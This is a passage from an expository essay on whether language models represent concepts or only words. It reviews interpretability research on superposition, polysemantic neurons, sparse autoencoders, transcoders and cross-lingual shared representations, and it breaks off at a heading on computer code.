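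On 1,000 texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the actual input from the six heads. Gibson measured this with "the" as the current token, so the differences came from the context. The method works less well for texts such as the Bible that have an unusual proportion of common words like "the" and "of". It also doesn't transfer easily to the many newer models that represent word position differently.

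These neurons don't fit the description of a system that has only words, because Commonwealth English is a property of a whole text rather than of any single word. But the neuron detects this property by adding up evidence from individual words, which is the kind of statistics that critics have in mind. An American article about the BBC and Liverpool would probably raise its activation too. Later layers could use such neurons to interpret ambiguous words. For example, an active astronomy neuron is evidence that "star" refers to a ball of gas rather than an actor.

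### Which theory of meaning a transformer resembles

Grindrod asks which theory of word meaning this process most resembles. His argument assumes that language models interpret sentences successfully and that the contextual vectors are the interpretation. Critics of language models would reject this assumption, but he suggests they can still treat a transformer as a scientific model of how interpretation might work.

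He first argues that transformers are contextualist. Attention can change any word's vector, even if nothing about the word requires it. A minimalist expects context to affect "I" or "now", but in a transformer it also changes the vectors for "green" and "seven".

Unlike Elman, Grindrod holds that words have stored meanings. Every word in a transformer starts from a static embedding, and the clusters in RoBERTa suggest that these embeddings contain a good deal of information about meaning. He also rejects the radical contextualist view that stored word meanings are the wrong kind of thing to be part of what a sentence expresses, because static embeddings and contextual vectors have the same number of components and both contain semantic information. His theory falls between minimalism and radical contextualism, with each word having a standing meaning that context almost always modifies.

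He again finds a combination of two theories of polysemy. The static embedding acts as a core meaning, and the contextual vectors can fall anywhere within a continuous region. Unusually, the same account applies to homonyms. "Rock" has one core that lies somewhere between its stone and music senses, even though they are unrelated.

The vectors have the same number of components because each block adds its output to the same stream. This is true even in an untrained transformer, so it is not evidence about meaning. The contrast with Elman is also smaller than Grindrod suggests. Elman's network multiplies the code for each word by learned input weights, which gives every word a fixed vector before context has any effect. If a static embedding counts as a stored meaning, Elman's network has stored meanings too. The transformer and Elman's network differ mainly in how they combine a word with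 its context.

### Whether a different vector is a different meaning

A word's vector is different in almost every text, but Grindrod gives an example that counts against taking this as support for Casasanto and Lupyan's claim that all words are infinitely polysemous. The vectors for "Birds fly" change if the sentence "London is the capital of France" comes first, although "Birds fly" still describes the same thing. He takes this to show that contextual vectors contain more than the meaning of the sentence. Judging by Ethayarajh's results, "the" would also have more meanings than most homonyms if every new vector were a new meaning.

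The vector for "bank" can change while the word's meaning stays the same. Suppose we add a third number to the vector that records whether the text has mentioned France. The vector might then be (3.46, 1.27, 0) in one text and (3.46, 1.27, 5) in another. These vectors are far apart, but the water number minus the money number is 2.19 in both. If the model uses this difference to answer questions about the bank, it will treat the word the same way both times. Whether two vectors represent the same meaning therefore depends on how the rest of the model uses them.

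Some of the variation within a sense may still be variation in meaning, because distances between BERT's vectors predicted response times in Trott and Bergen's experiments even when the sense stayed the same.

A word can also have the same vector in contexts where its meaning differs. A left-to-right model, for example, has exactly the same vector at "bank" in "the bank of the river" and "the bank of England". In such sentences, the vector at the word's own position cannot be the word's meaning.

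## Words with several meanings and neurons with several meanings

The vector for "bank" changes with its context, but many of the same neurons may be active at the word whichever kind of bank it means. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it is active for several apparently unrelated things. People easily confuse this term with the similar word "polysemous".

### Polysemy and polysemanticity

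Polysemy is a property of words such as "newspaper", while polysemanticity is a property of neurons. Many of the studies below also use "polysemous" for homonyms such as "bank". In his blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), Scott Alexander describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, though no word has all three meanings.

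Alexander was writing about research by the AI company Anthropic on a small language model. In the comments, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins suggested that humanists and poets could help. She wrote that in a line like "My true love is fair", the ambiguity of "fair" is the point, so researchers shouldn't try to match each sign with one meaning. Alexander replied that the ambiguity of words and the ambiguity of neurons are "two totally different concepts/ideas". Another commenter, Bill Benzon, agreed with Alexander and suggested a comparison with speech sounds instead. He reposted his remarks in *Distinctive features in phonology and "polysemanticity" in neural networks* (2023).

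English has between 38 and 49 sounds that distinguish words, depending on the variety. The linguists Roman Jakobson and Morris Halle described sounds like these with only 14 features, such as voicing. Each sound is a combination of features, and each feature occurs in many sounds. In the same way, each concept could correspond to a combination of neurons, and each neuron could take part in many concepts.

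This explains how a few neurons can represent many concepts, but not how they can represent several at once without mixing them up. Speech avoids this problem because people produce sounds one after another. But a sentence can be about a river, a loan and a violin at the same time, and the combinations for all three then add up in the same neurons.

Although polysemy and polysemanticity are different properties, they can occur together:

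| What activates the neuron | Is an ambiguous word among the causes? | Is the neuron polysemantic? |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank" in sentences about rivers, "shore" and "Ufer" | Yes | No |
| Cat faces and the fronts of cars | No | Yes |
| "Bank", whether it means a riverside or a lender | Yes | Yes if one counts meanings, no if one counts words |

### Three features in two neurons

The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, but they can also occur without it. In the earlier example with two neurons and two meanings of "bank", one of the neurons mixed word and meaning even though there were enough neurons for both. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* distinguishes superposition, the claim that features outnumber the dimensions available, from three claims that are easily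 confused with it: neurons do more than one thing, features involve more than one neuron, and each feature is inactive most of the time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a very simple network for studying the idea:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The list x contains the strength of each feature. The network has to store these strengths in a shorter list h and then recover them as y. Suppose that there are three features, for riversides, lenders and violins, and only two neurons. The network can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the other two:

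- riverside: (1, 0)
- lender: (−0.5, 0.87)
- violin: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores features by adding up the directions of the active ones. It reads a feature by taking the inner product of that sum with the feature's direction and replacing negative values with zero. The constant b is zero here. Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

| Active features | The two neurons | Inner products (riverside, lender, violin) | Readouts |
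|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Riverside and lender | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readouts are perfect. When two are active, the network still identifies the right features, but at half their strength. When three are active, their directions cancel and the readouts are all zero.

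Interference begins as soon as a second feature is active. If the riverside has strength 1 and the lender has strength a, the riverside's readout is 1 − a/2 and the lender's is a − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. At a = 0.4, the readouts are 0.8 for the riverside and 0 for the lender.

Whether the 120-degree arrangement reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each feature is present, with a strength of 1, in 1 per cent of texts, independently of the others. A network that gives riversides and lenders a neuron each and ignores violins has an average squared error of 0.01, compared with about 0.00015 for the 120-degree arrangement. But if each feature is present in half of all texts, the 120-degree arrangement has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.5.

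Experiments with trained networks show a similar pattern. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks with 20 features and five dimensions stored more features as the features became rarer. They first stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, with a positive value standing for one feature and a negative value for the other. Alexander describes a network with 400 features and 30 neurons. It used triangles like the one above and, when features were even rarer, packed eight features into three neurons. A network can also drop some features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes this partial representation from a full one, in which every feature has a direction.

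In a real model with thousands of dimensions, directions can be almost at right angles, so each pair interferes much less than in this example, but many more features may be active at once. According to a 2025 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers' ability to ever analyse a whole network may depend on whether they can ignore the resulting unwanted connections between features.

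In the example, neuron 1 has a value of 1 for riversides and −0.5 for both lenders and violins. Someone who looked only at positive values would call it a riverside neuron. Violins have no neuron of their own, although the network recovers a violin perfectly when nothing else is active. The critics' single-neuron reading would therefore be true for violins and nearly false for riversides. Rotating all three directions by 15 degrees would leave every readout unchanged, but both neurons would then respond to all three features. The single-neuron reading would then be true for all three.

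If the three features were concepts, the distributed reading, that the model represents no concept anywhere, would be false in both cases. The arithmetic doesn't show that they are, because the same directions could equally stand for the tokens "bank", "loan" and "violin". Finding out requires examining what the directions in a trained model respond to.

### Neurons that respond to the same word

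Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined how much of the overlap between neurons' responses comes from words rather than concepts. They studied nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, from BERT to LLaMA-2-70B. From SemCor, the collection of texts with labelled word senses, they chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses. They then compared the activations of feed-forward neurons in pairs of sentences of the four kinds described earlier:

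| Pair of sentences | Example | Overlap of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning | Two uses of "bank" for a riverside | Highest |
| Same word, different meaning | "Bank" for a riverside and for a lender | Second (0.117 in LLaMA-2-70B) |
| Different word, same meaning | "Bank" and "shore" | Third (0.076 in LLaMA-2-70B) |
| Different word, different meaning | "Bank" and "violin" | Lowest |

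In all nine models, the overlap, measured as average cosine similarity, was higher for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa tested three of the models on 20 nouns from Wikipedia articles and found the same difference.

To measure the balance, they calculated the ratio

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

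R is above zero if the word matters more than the meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa's checks suggest that the two effects are roughly additive. If they are, sharing a word accounts for (1 + R)/2 of the range and sharing a meaning accounts for the rest. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the part due to meaning rose from 13 per cent to about 35 per cent.

These figures probably understate the effect of meaning. The synonyms came from the database WordNet and are often inexact. The measurements also came from the ambiguous word itself, so in left-to-right models they miss any context that comes later.

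Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the model does more than inherit this pattern from its static embeddings, because R was higher in the first layer than in the embeddings for every left-to-right model they compared. But in every later layer for which they give figures, R was lower than in the embeddings. The results are therefore compatible with a model that starts with the word and gradually adds information about its meaning.

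Few individual neurons distinguished the senses well. For each neuron, Ait Hou and Hwa divided the difference between its average activations for the two senses by its standard deviation. Less than 1 per cent of neurons in BERT and GPT-2 scored above 2, the threshold for counting as sense-selective. Neurons that scored below 0.5 and were active enough counted as sense-blind. Two thirds of the neurons that most reliably detected a particular word were sense-blind.

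They also tested whether these groups affect the output. In GPT-2, they replaced the activations of about 140 neurons at a time with their average values and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. Replacing the neurons selective for one of the two senses raised perplexity by 2.62 for that sense and 0.10 for the other. The result was less clear for the neurons selective for the second sense, with perplexity rising by 0.55 for that sense and falling by 0.10 for the first. Replacing random neurons lowered perplexity by similar amounts (0.64 and 0.32).

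The distinction made some difference in practice. A classifier had to identify the sense of 20 ambiguous words from GPT-2's neurons:

| Neurons available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 89.8% |
| All | 88.3% |
| Sense-blind | 83.6% |

Even the sense-blind neurons, taken together, contained a good deal of information about the word's sense. This is what one would expect if some of that information is spread over many neurons, each of which hardly distinguishes the senses.

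Ait Hou and Hwa also tried ROME, a method that edits a model's knowledge by changing feed-forward weights. They edited the prediction for one sense of a word and measured how well the other sense survived. Selectivity was 0.540 when they edited only sense-selective neurons, 0.519 when they edited all neurons, and 0.512 when they edited only sense-blind ones. The improvement over the standard method was statistically significant but small.

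In a further experiment, removing 50 directions associated with word form reportedly reversed the difference between same-word and same-meaning overlap. This result needs checking because, according to the paper's table, the removal raised same-word overlap and lowered same-meaning overlap, which would have widened the difference.

The study partly supports critics by showing that some neurons that look as if they combine several concepts simply detect a word. In those cases, superposition does not explain why a concept neuron is missing. When the texts contained ambiguous words, about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that made neurons look polysemantic shared a word form. But a cautious correction for this removed only about 10 per cent of GPT-2's neurons from the list of polysemantic ones, so most polysemanticity remains to be explained.

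The study doesn't support the claim that models contain only words, because different words with the same meaning produced more overlap than unrelated words. The overlap measure also covers the whole activation pattern, so word neurons can dominate it even if a small group of neurons reliably represents the concept. However, a sense-selective neuron may represent one sense of one word rather than a concept.

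### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of a finished model. In the standard version, as Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, describe it, the autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f and then tries to rebuild x:

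f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is a direction. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature activation, plus the constant b_dec. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total feature activation, which favours rebuilding each vector from a few features. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Training also restricts the length of the directions, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the second term by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

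Minegishi and colleagues normally set λ to 0.05. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 numbers, and their standard autoencoder had 32 times as many features, or 24,576.

The example with 120-degree angles shows why this can work. A text about violins gives the vector (−0.5, −0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the violin direction can rebuild this vector with one feature at an activation of 1, for a loss of 0.05 · 1 = 0.05. An autoencoder whose directions are the two neurons and their opposites needs two features, with activations of 0.5 and 0.87, for a loss of 0.05 · 1.37, or about 0.07. Training therefore favours the violin direction.

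A weakness of this method is that the autoencoder can learn a single feature for two separate meanings. A text about a riverside and a lender gives the vector (0.5, 0.87). With the two correct directions, the autoencoder needs two activations of 1 and has a loss of 0.10. With a fourth direction that points exactly at (0.5, 0.87), it needs only one activation of 1 and has a loss of 0.05. When such texts are common and the autoencoder has spare features, learning a feature for "riverside and lender together" therefore lowers the loss. The loss is lower for shorter descriptions of the activations, whether or not the model itself uses the same parts.

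### Autoencoders and ambiguous words

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features separate word senses, whereas researchers usually judge autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild activations and how few features they need. They used 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context task. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs. For each sentence, they identified the feature with the highest activation at that word. Ideally, this feature would be the same in both sentences when the word's meaning is the same, and different otherwise.

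Autoencoders that other researchers had published gave these results:

| Model | Same top feature when the meaning is the same | Same top feature when the meaning differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. In GPT-2, the top feature contained some information about the sense, but it was usually the same for both senses. In the other two models, it was almost unrelated to the sense.

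Some individual examples looked better. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the top feature in GPT-2 promoted tokens such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, a different feature promoted "occupied" and "vacated". But for "ball" meaning a dance, the top token was "oons", which completes "balloons". That feature seems to be about the spelling of "ball" rather than dances.

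In layer 4, increasing the number of features from eight to 64 per number in the vector raised accuracy from 60 to 67 per cent, but adding more brought no further improvement. Newer autoencoder designs, which reconstruct the vector more accurately for a given number of active features, separated the senses less well than the standard design.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may detect the word itself while a weaker one represents its sense. Ait Hou and Hwa avoided this limitation by examining all the features that were regularly active at an ambiguous word. Depending on the layer, 18 to 36 per cent of these features in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M were about equally active for both senses. An autoencoder for GPT-2 with four times as many features had nearly the same problem.

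Ait Hou and Hwa describe such features as representing a word form rather than a concept, but this doesn't quite fit their best example, a feature in GPT-2 that didn't distinguish the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". The feature was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it can hardly represent the form of any one of those words. It might respond to something unrelated to either form or meaning, such as a word's position in the sentence. The 18 to 36 per cent of features that blend senses are therefore not necessarily all word detectors. The other features don't all represent concepts either, since many may distinguish the senses only weakly.

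### What can go wrong with learned features

The features an autoencoder finds can depend on its size. Alexander describes a case from Anthropic's research on a language model with 512 neurons. An autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for the word "the" in mathematical texts. A larger one with 16,384 features had separate features for "the" in machine learning, in complex analysis, and in topology and abstract algebra. Researchers call this feature splitting. It makes counting a model's concepts difficult, because the count depends partly on how many features researchers give the autoencoder.

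A feature from the same research responded to the word "God" and made "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" more likely as the next token. Alexander expects a larger model to separate God from Godzilla. The examples that activated the feature most were all uses of the word "God", so it may well be a token feature. It was still more specific than the model's neurons, since the neuron that contributed most to it responded mainly to text in other languages.

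*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* mentions two more problems. One is absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. For example, a feature for birds might be inactive at "penguin" because a penguin feature already covers it. A researcher who tested the bird feature on penguins would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat them as birds. The other problem is that the rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. The remaining error can affect the model's output, and nobody can interpret it.

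Korznikov and colleagues' results with partly random autoencoders showed that a successful intervention, such as steering with the Golden Gate feature, doesn't rule out these problems. Steering with a feature that doesn't distinguish between a word's senses also has the unwanted effect of changing all of them, according to Ait Hou and Hwa.

If the features are really in the model, two training runs should also find the same ones. In the research that Alexander describes, features in one autoencoder and their closest matches in another had a median correlation of 0.72. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this more strictly in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. They trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, using different random starting weights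 for each run. Of about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other run.

Some researchers use the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the idea that a network's activations consist entirely of separate features, so that a complete list would explain what the network does. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* includes the view that this looks less plausible than the simpler guess that networks are hard to understand and can't easily be divided into parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski discuss a case that suggests why a list can mislead. To start a new line at the right point, a model needs the number of characters since the last line break. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found several features for this count, each most active at a different position in the line. A list that describes each feature correctly still hides the fact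 that they divide up a single continuous quantity.

Even if the strong hypothesis is false, a model could represent some concepts as directions, and a single such concept would refute the distributed reading.

### Several concepts at different levels of one neuron

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that a neuron that responds to several concepts can still be useful as a representation of each one, because the strength of its response differs between them. In several kinds of language model, they found that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept also responded to others, but the activations for each concept formed a distinct, often bell-shaped distribution with little overlap.

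Suppose a neuron has values of around 2 for riversides and around 5 for violins. Setting the neuron to zero in every text would remove its contribution to both. Setting it to zero only when its value is between 1 and 3 would remove just its contribution to riversides. Haider and colleagues report that such interventions still controlled the intended concept and did much less damage to other concepts and to the model's general performance.

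A network could in principle use such ranges itself. If n is the neuron's value, the next layer could calculate

ReLU(n − 1) − 2 · ReLU(n − 2) + ReLU(n − 3)

The result is 1 at n = 2 and 0 everywhere outside the range from 1 to 3, including at n = 5. But the fact that an experimenter can separate two concepts this way doesn't show that the model does. A third, untested concept might produce values in the same range. And if a text is about both riversides and violins, their contributions might add up to 7, which is in neither range.

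Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly harder to interpret when the examples came from the full range of activations. A neuron might therefore stand for one thing when it is very active and for a mixture of things when it is only slightly active.

### The case for going back to neurons

For several years, many researchers thought learned features were the right units of analysis, rather than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage because many of them used the feed-forward block's output, after W_out has mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves.

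The paper's main test used sentences such as "The parents ...", after which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers ranked the neurons by estimated influence on this preference, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost completely, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. When the researchers used the numbers in the block's output and the older way of estimating influence, they had needed about 100 times as many units as with neurons.

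Subject-verb agreement is a matter of grammar, but the paper also includes a task closer to concepts, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. To do this, the model first has to identify the state. The paper reports small sets of neurons for this intermediate step, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. If the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, neurons that represent "Texas" in this way would be hard to describe as word neurons, and they would also be a small group rather than a single neuron.

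Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with 13 published transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output weights. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half of all feature activations in many of the models and 83 per cent in the largest. They were usually rare in early layers.

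The features that copied neurons were also the most reliable. In the pair of transcoders with about a million features each, almost half of the features with a match in the other run were copies of neurons, and the share was higher in smaller transcoders. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features corresponding to these neurons in three transcoders. When they removed the features' contributions, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

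Neurons did much worse on specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best predicted it. In 75.6 per cent of cases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase. For neurons the figure was close to zero, although they had predicted the phrases almost perfectly. A neuron can therefore do very well on a probing test without representing what the test looks for.

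Models with many small experts may have more room for specific neurons. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, the same test succeeded for 20.1 per cent of phrases.

A combination of neurons can be specific to a colour even when none of the individual neurons is. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", no neuron in layer 22 was dedicated to red, but three polysemantic neurons were active. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. When a neuron and its related feature were both active, the neuron's activations formed a group separate from its responses to unrelated things.

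A search of that layer would find a direction for "red" but, as critics would predict, no "red" neuron. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents features like these. The combination may be a unit that the model uses, or a convenient summary of three neurons that later layers read separately.

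## Whether a concept layer forms in training or has to be built in

A concept can be spread over several neurons and still be represented at one depth of the network. If the residual stream at some depth depended more on a text's meaning than on its wording, the critics would be wrong that a concept layer is missing. All layers of a standard transformer have the same design, so only training could cause this difference between depths.

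Researchers look for a concept layer by keeping the meaning fixed and changing the words. Bau Lab's *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, the introduction to a course on the internals of language models, defines concepts as whatever stays the same through such changes. Translations are especially useful because an English sentence and its Chinese translation share almost no tokens.

### Grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

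Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, examined DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged many sentence vectors, which should keep what the sentences have in common and cancel most of the rest. To isolate grammar, they used sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To isolate meaning, they used a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

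They first measured how similar the model's vectors are for two matched sets, such as English sentences and their paraphrases. For each sentence, they found its nearest neighbour in the first set and then checked how that neighbour's partner ranked in the second set, where rank 1 is the nearest. If r₁ is the average rank, r₂ is the average when the two sets change places, and N is the number of sentences, then

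similarity = 1 − (r₁ + r₂) / N

With 2,000 sentences and average ranks of 200 in both directions, the similarity is 0.8. If the two sets were unrelated, the average ranks would be about 1,000 and the similarity would be 0.

Sentences with the same grammar had a similarity above 0.7 in every layer. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, was highest in the central ones, and did not clearly fall until the last layer. Results were broadly similar in two smaller models, although in one of them, Gemma 3 12B, the similarity between paraphrases peaked earlier and then dipped.

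Acevedo and colleagues then removed the average from each sentence's vector. If X is the vector and T is the average of the translations, the new vector is

X − ((X · T) / |T|²) · T

For example, if X is (3, 4) and T is (2, 0), removing the part of X in the direction of T leaves (0, 4). Removing this part greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the central layers. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect.

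They also tested how well a probe could identify a sentence's grammatical pattern, and how often a sentence's paraphrase was among its three nearest neighbours:

| What they removed from the vector | Grammatical pattern identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's own meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| Another sentence's meaning average | 85% | 83% |
| The sentence's own grammar average | 10% | 90% |
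| Another sentence's grammar average | 81% | 85% |

The model therefore seems to store grammar and meaning largely in different directions. The separation is incomplete, because removing the grammar average made paraphrases easier to find in this test but lowered their similarity on the rank measure.

The meaning average also misses a good deal. After it was removed, the paraphrase was still among the nearest three in 66 per cent of cases. The paraphrases often share words with the original ("The rules must be followed with care" and "We must carefully observe the rules"), which may help keep them close. The table also gives each score for the layer where it was highest, so the 66 per cent could come from a layer where removing the average had little effect. Even in the central layers, the grammar and meaning averages together accounted for at most about 40 per cent of the vectors' squared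 length. The sentences had no more than ten words, and Acevedo and colleagues did not test whether the averages affect the text the model generates.

### Moving a concept from one translation to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did test effects on the output. They used activation patching on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, to find out whether the model can combine a concept from one text with a language from another. One of their examples works like this:

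1. The source text contains five German words with their Italian translations, followed by the German word for "book". It stops just before the Italian translation, which should be "libro".
2. The target text contains five French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word for "lemon". It stops just before the Chinese translation.
3. The researchers run the model on the source text and save the vector at the last token after a certain layer.
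4. They run the model on the target text, replace the vector at the last token after the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.
5. They add up the probabilities of all the ways to begin the word for "book" in Italian, and do the same for "book" in Chinese and for "lemon" in both languages.

They repeated this for every layer and for 200 pairs of texts. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

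| Layer where they replaced the vector | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| About 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, the replacement did not change the answer. From layer 12, the saved vector contained the information that the answer should be in Italian, but the concept had not yet reached the last position. The later layers therefore took the concept from the French word for "lemon" earlier in the target text, and the model produced "limone", which was correct in neither text. In the last group of layers, the saved vector also contained the concept of a book.

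To get the remaining combination, "book" in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vectors at the word to be translated, instead of at the last token, from a chosen layer onwards. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" if the replacement began at any layer up to 15. Starting later didn't work, because the information needed from the word had already been transferred to the last position.

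These results fit two explanations. The model might have one representation of a book that all the languages share, or it might have a separate representation for each language and a separate procedure for translating between each pair. Dumas and colleagues distinguished the two by averaging vectors for the same concept from five texts with different language pairs and putting the average into the French–Chinese text. The input languages of the five texts were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian.

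Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared concept part and a language part, both of length 1, and the five language parts are at right angles to one another. Averaging the five vectors leaves the concept part at length 1 but shrinks the language part to 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the concept should stand out more clearly. If each language instead had its own unrelated vector for "book", the average would be a mixture that no translation procedure could use.

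The averaged vector made the correct Chinese word more probable than a vector from a single text did. Averaging over several texts with the same two languages did not improve the result, so the gain came from mixing languages. The same happened in five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

In a further experiment, the researchers put the averaged vector into a text that called for a dictionary definition. By one measure of similarity in meaning, the resulting definitions were about as close to those in a reference work as the definitions the model gave when it received the word itself, and sometimes closer. This would be very unlikely if the vector only helped to select the right Chinese token.

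The evidence from Dumas and colleagues is strong for the concepts they used, which were mostly everyday things that one can draw. They note that more complex concepts might behave differently, as might concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. Languages and concepts could also be entangled in ways their experiments cannot detect.

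Attention has to carry the concept from the word's position to the last position. Induction heads, a type of attention head, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. According to Bau Lab, work by Feucht and colleagues describes several pathways of this kind, which often use representations that are independent of language. A head that copied only tokens could not help with translation, because the German and Italian words for "book" are different tokens. Bau Lab gives no measurements for these heads.

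### Whether the shared representation is English

A model could produce all of Dumas and colleagues' results by first translating every word into English. The shared vector would then stand for the English word "book", and the critics could say that it does not represent a concept.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese texts and applied the unembedding table to the vectors in each layer, a technique called the logit lens. After layer 17 and until layer 31, the vectors were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself, and only at the very end were they closer to the Chinese word.

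Which language the middle layers lean towards depends on the training data. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, they leaned towards Chinese even when the text was English. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, they didn't clearly lean towards any language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning.

Yet BLOOM's vectors for a sentence and its translation were also more similar than its vectors for unrelated sentences. Wu and colleagues compared 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations in four models, and the difference in similarity was greatest in the middle layers of each model. A shared representation can therefore exist without a dominant language.

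In models with a dominant language, the nearest token may reveal less than it seems to, because the logit lens can only return tokens. A vector for the concept of a book will look like some word for "book", most likely one from the language that most shaped the unembedding table. A better test would be whether the shared vector inherits the ambiguities of English. If Llama replaced the German "Ufer" (riverbank) with the English "bank", it should sometimes translate "Ufer" into French as "banque" (a financial bank). Neither group of researchers reports such a test.

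Wu and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that similar vectors just reflect similar words. They paired English sentences with a logical notation that states who did what. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the notation lists Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. Swapping the two names in the notation changes the meaning but not the words, so a system that only recorded which words occur could not tell the two versions apart. The sentence's vector was closer to the correct version than to the swapped one, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

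### A hub for pictures, sounds and sums

Wu and colleagues named their hypothesis after a theory that the brain's anterior temporal lobes, which waste away in semantic dementia, are a hub connecting knowledge from vision, hearing and other sources. A language model with a similar hub would have one representation for words, pictures and sounds.

Whether a concept layer forms in training can be tested in models that receive pictures or sounds as well as text. In the vision-language models LLaVA and Chameleon, vectors for photographs were more similar to those for their own captions than to those for other captions. When LLaVA processed a plain red, green, blue or black image, the nearest token in its whole vocabulary to a patch of the image was the name of the colour up to about a fifth of the time. An audio model gave similar results for sounds such as a duck quacking. Nobody had trained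 these models specifically to make the vectors match, but they had all learned from pictures or sounds together with text, so the results don't transfer to models trained only on text.

The best evidence that models use the shared representation comes from arithmetic. Wu and colleagues gave Llama models unfinished sums such as "4=1+", which would normally continue with "3". In a late layer, they added the difference between the vectors for the English words "two" and "three". The models usually then wrote "4=1+2+1", which is still correct, whereas simply replacing the digit would have given "4=1+2". With a strong enough intervention, this happened in more than 90 per cent of cases. The English words had changed a calculation written in digits, and the models had adjusted the rest of the sum to fit.

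A similar intervention worked across languages. Adding the difference between the English words "Good" and "Bad" to the model's vectors made its Spanish and Chinese texts more positive, about as reliably as using the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words did. This is weaker evidence for specific concepts because positivity is a very general property of a text.

### Concept layers for computer code

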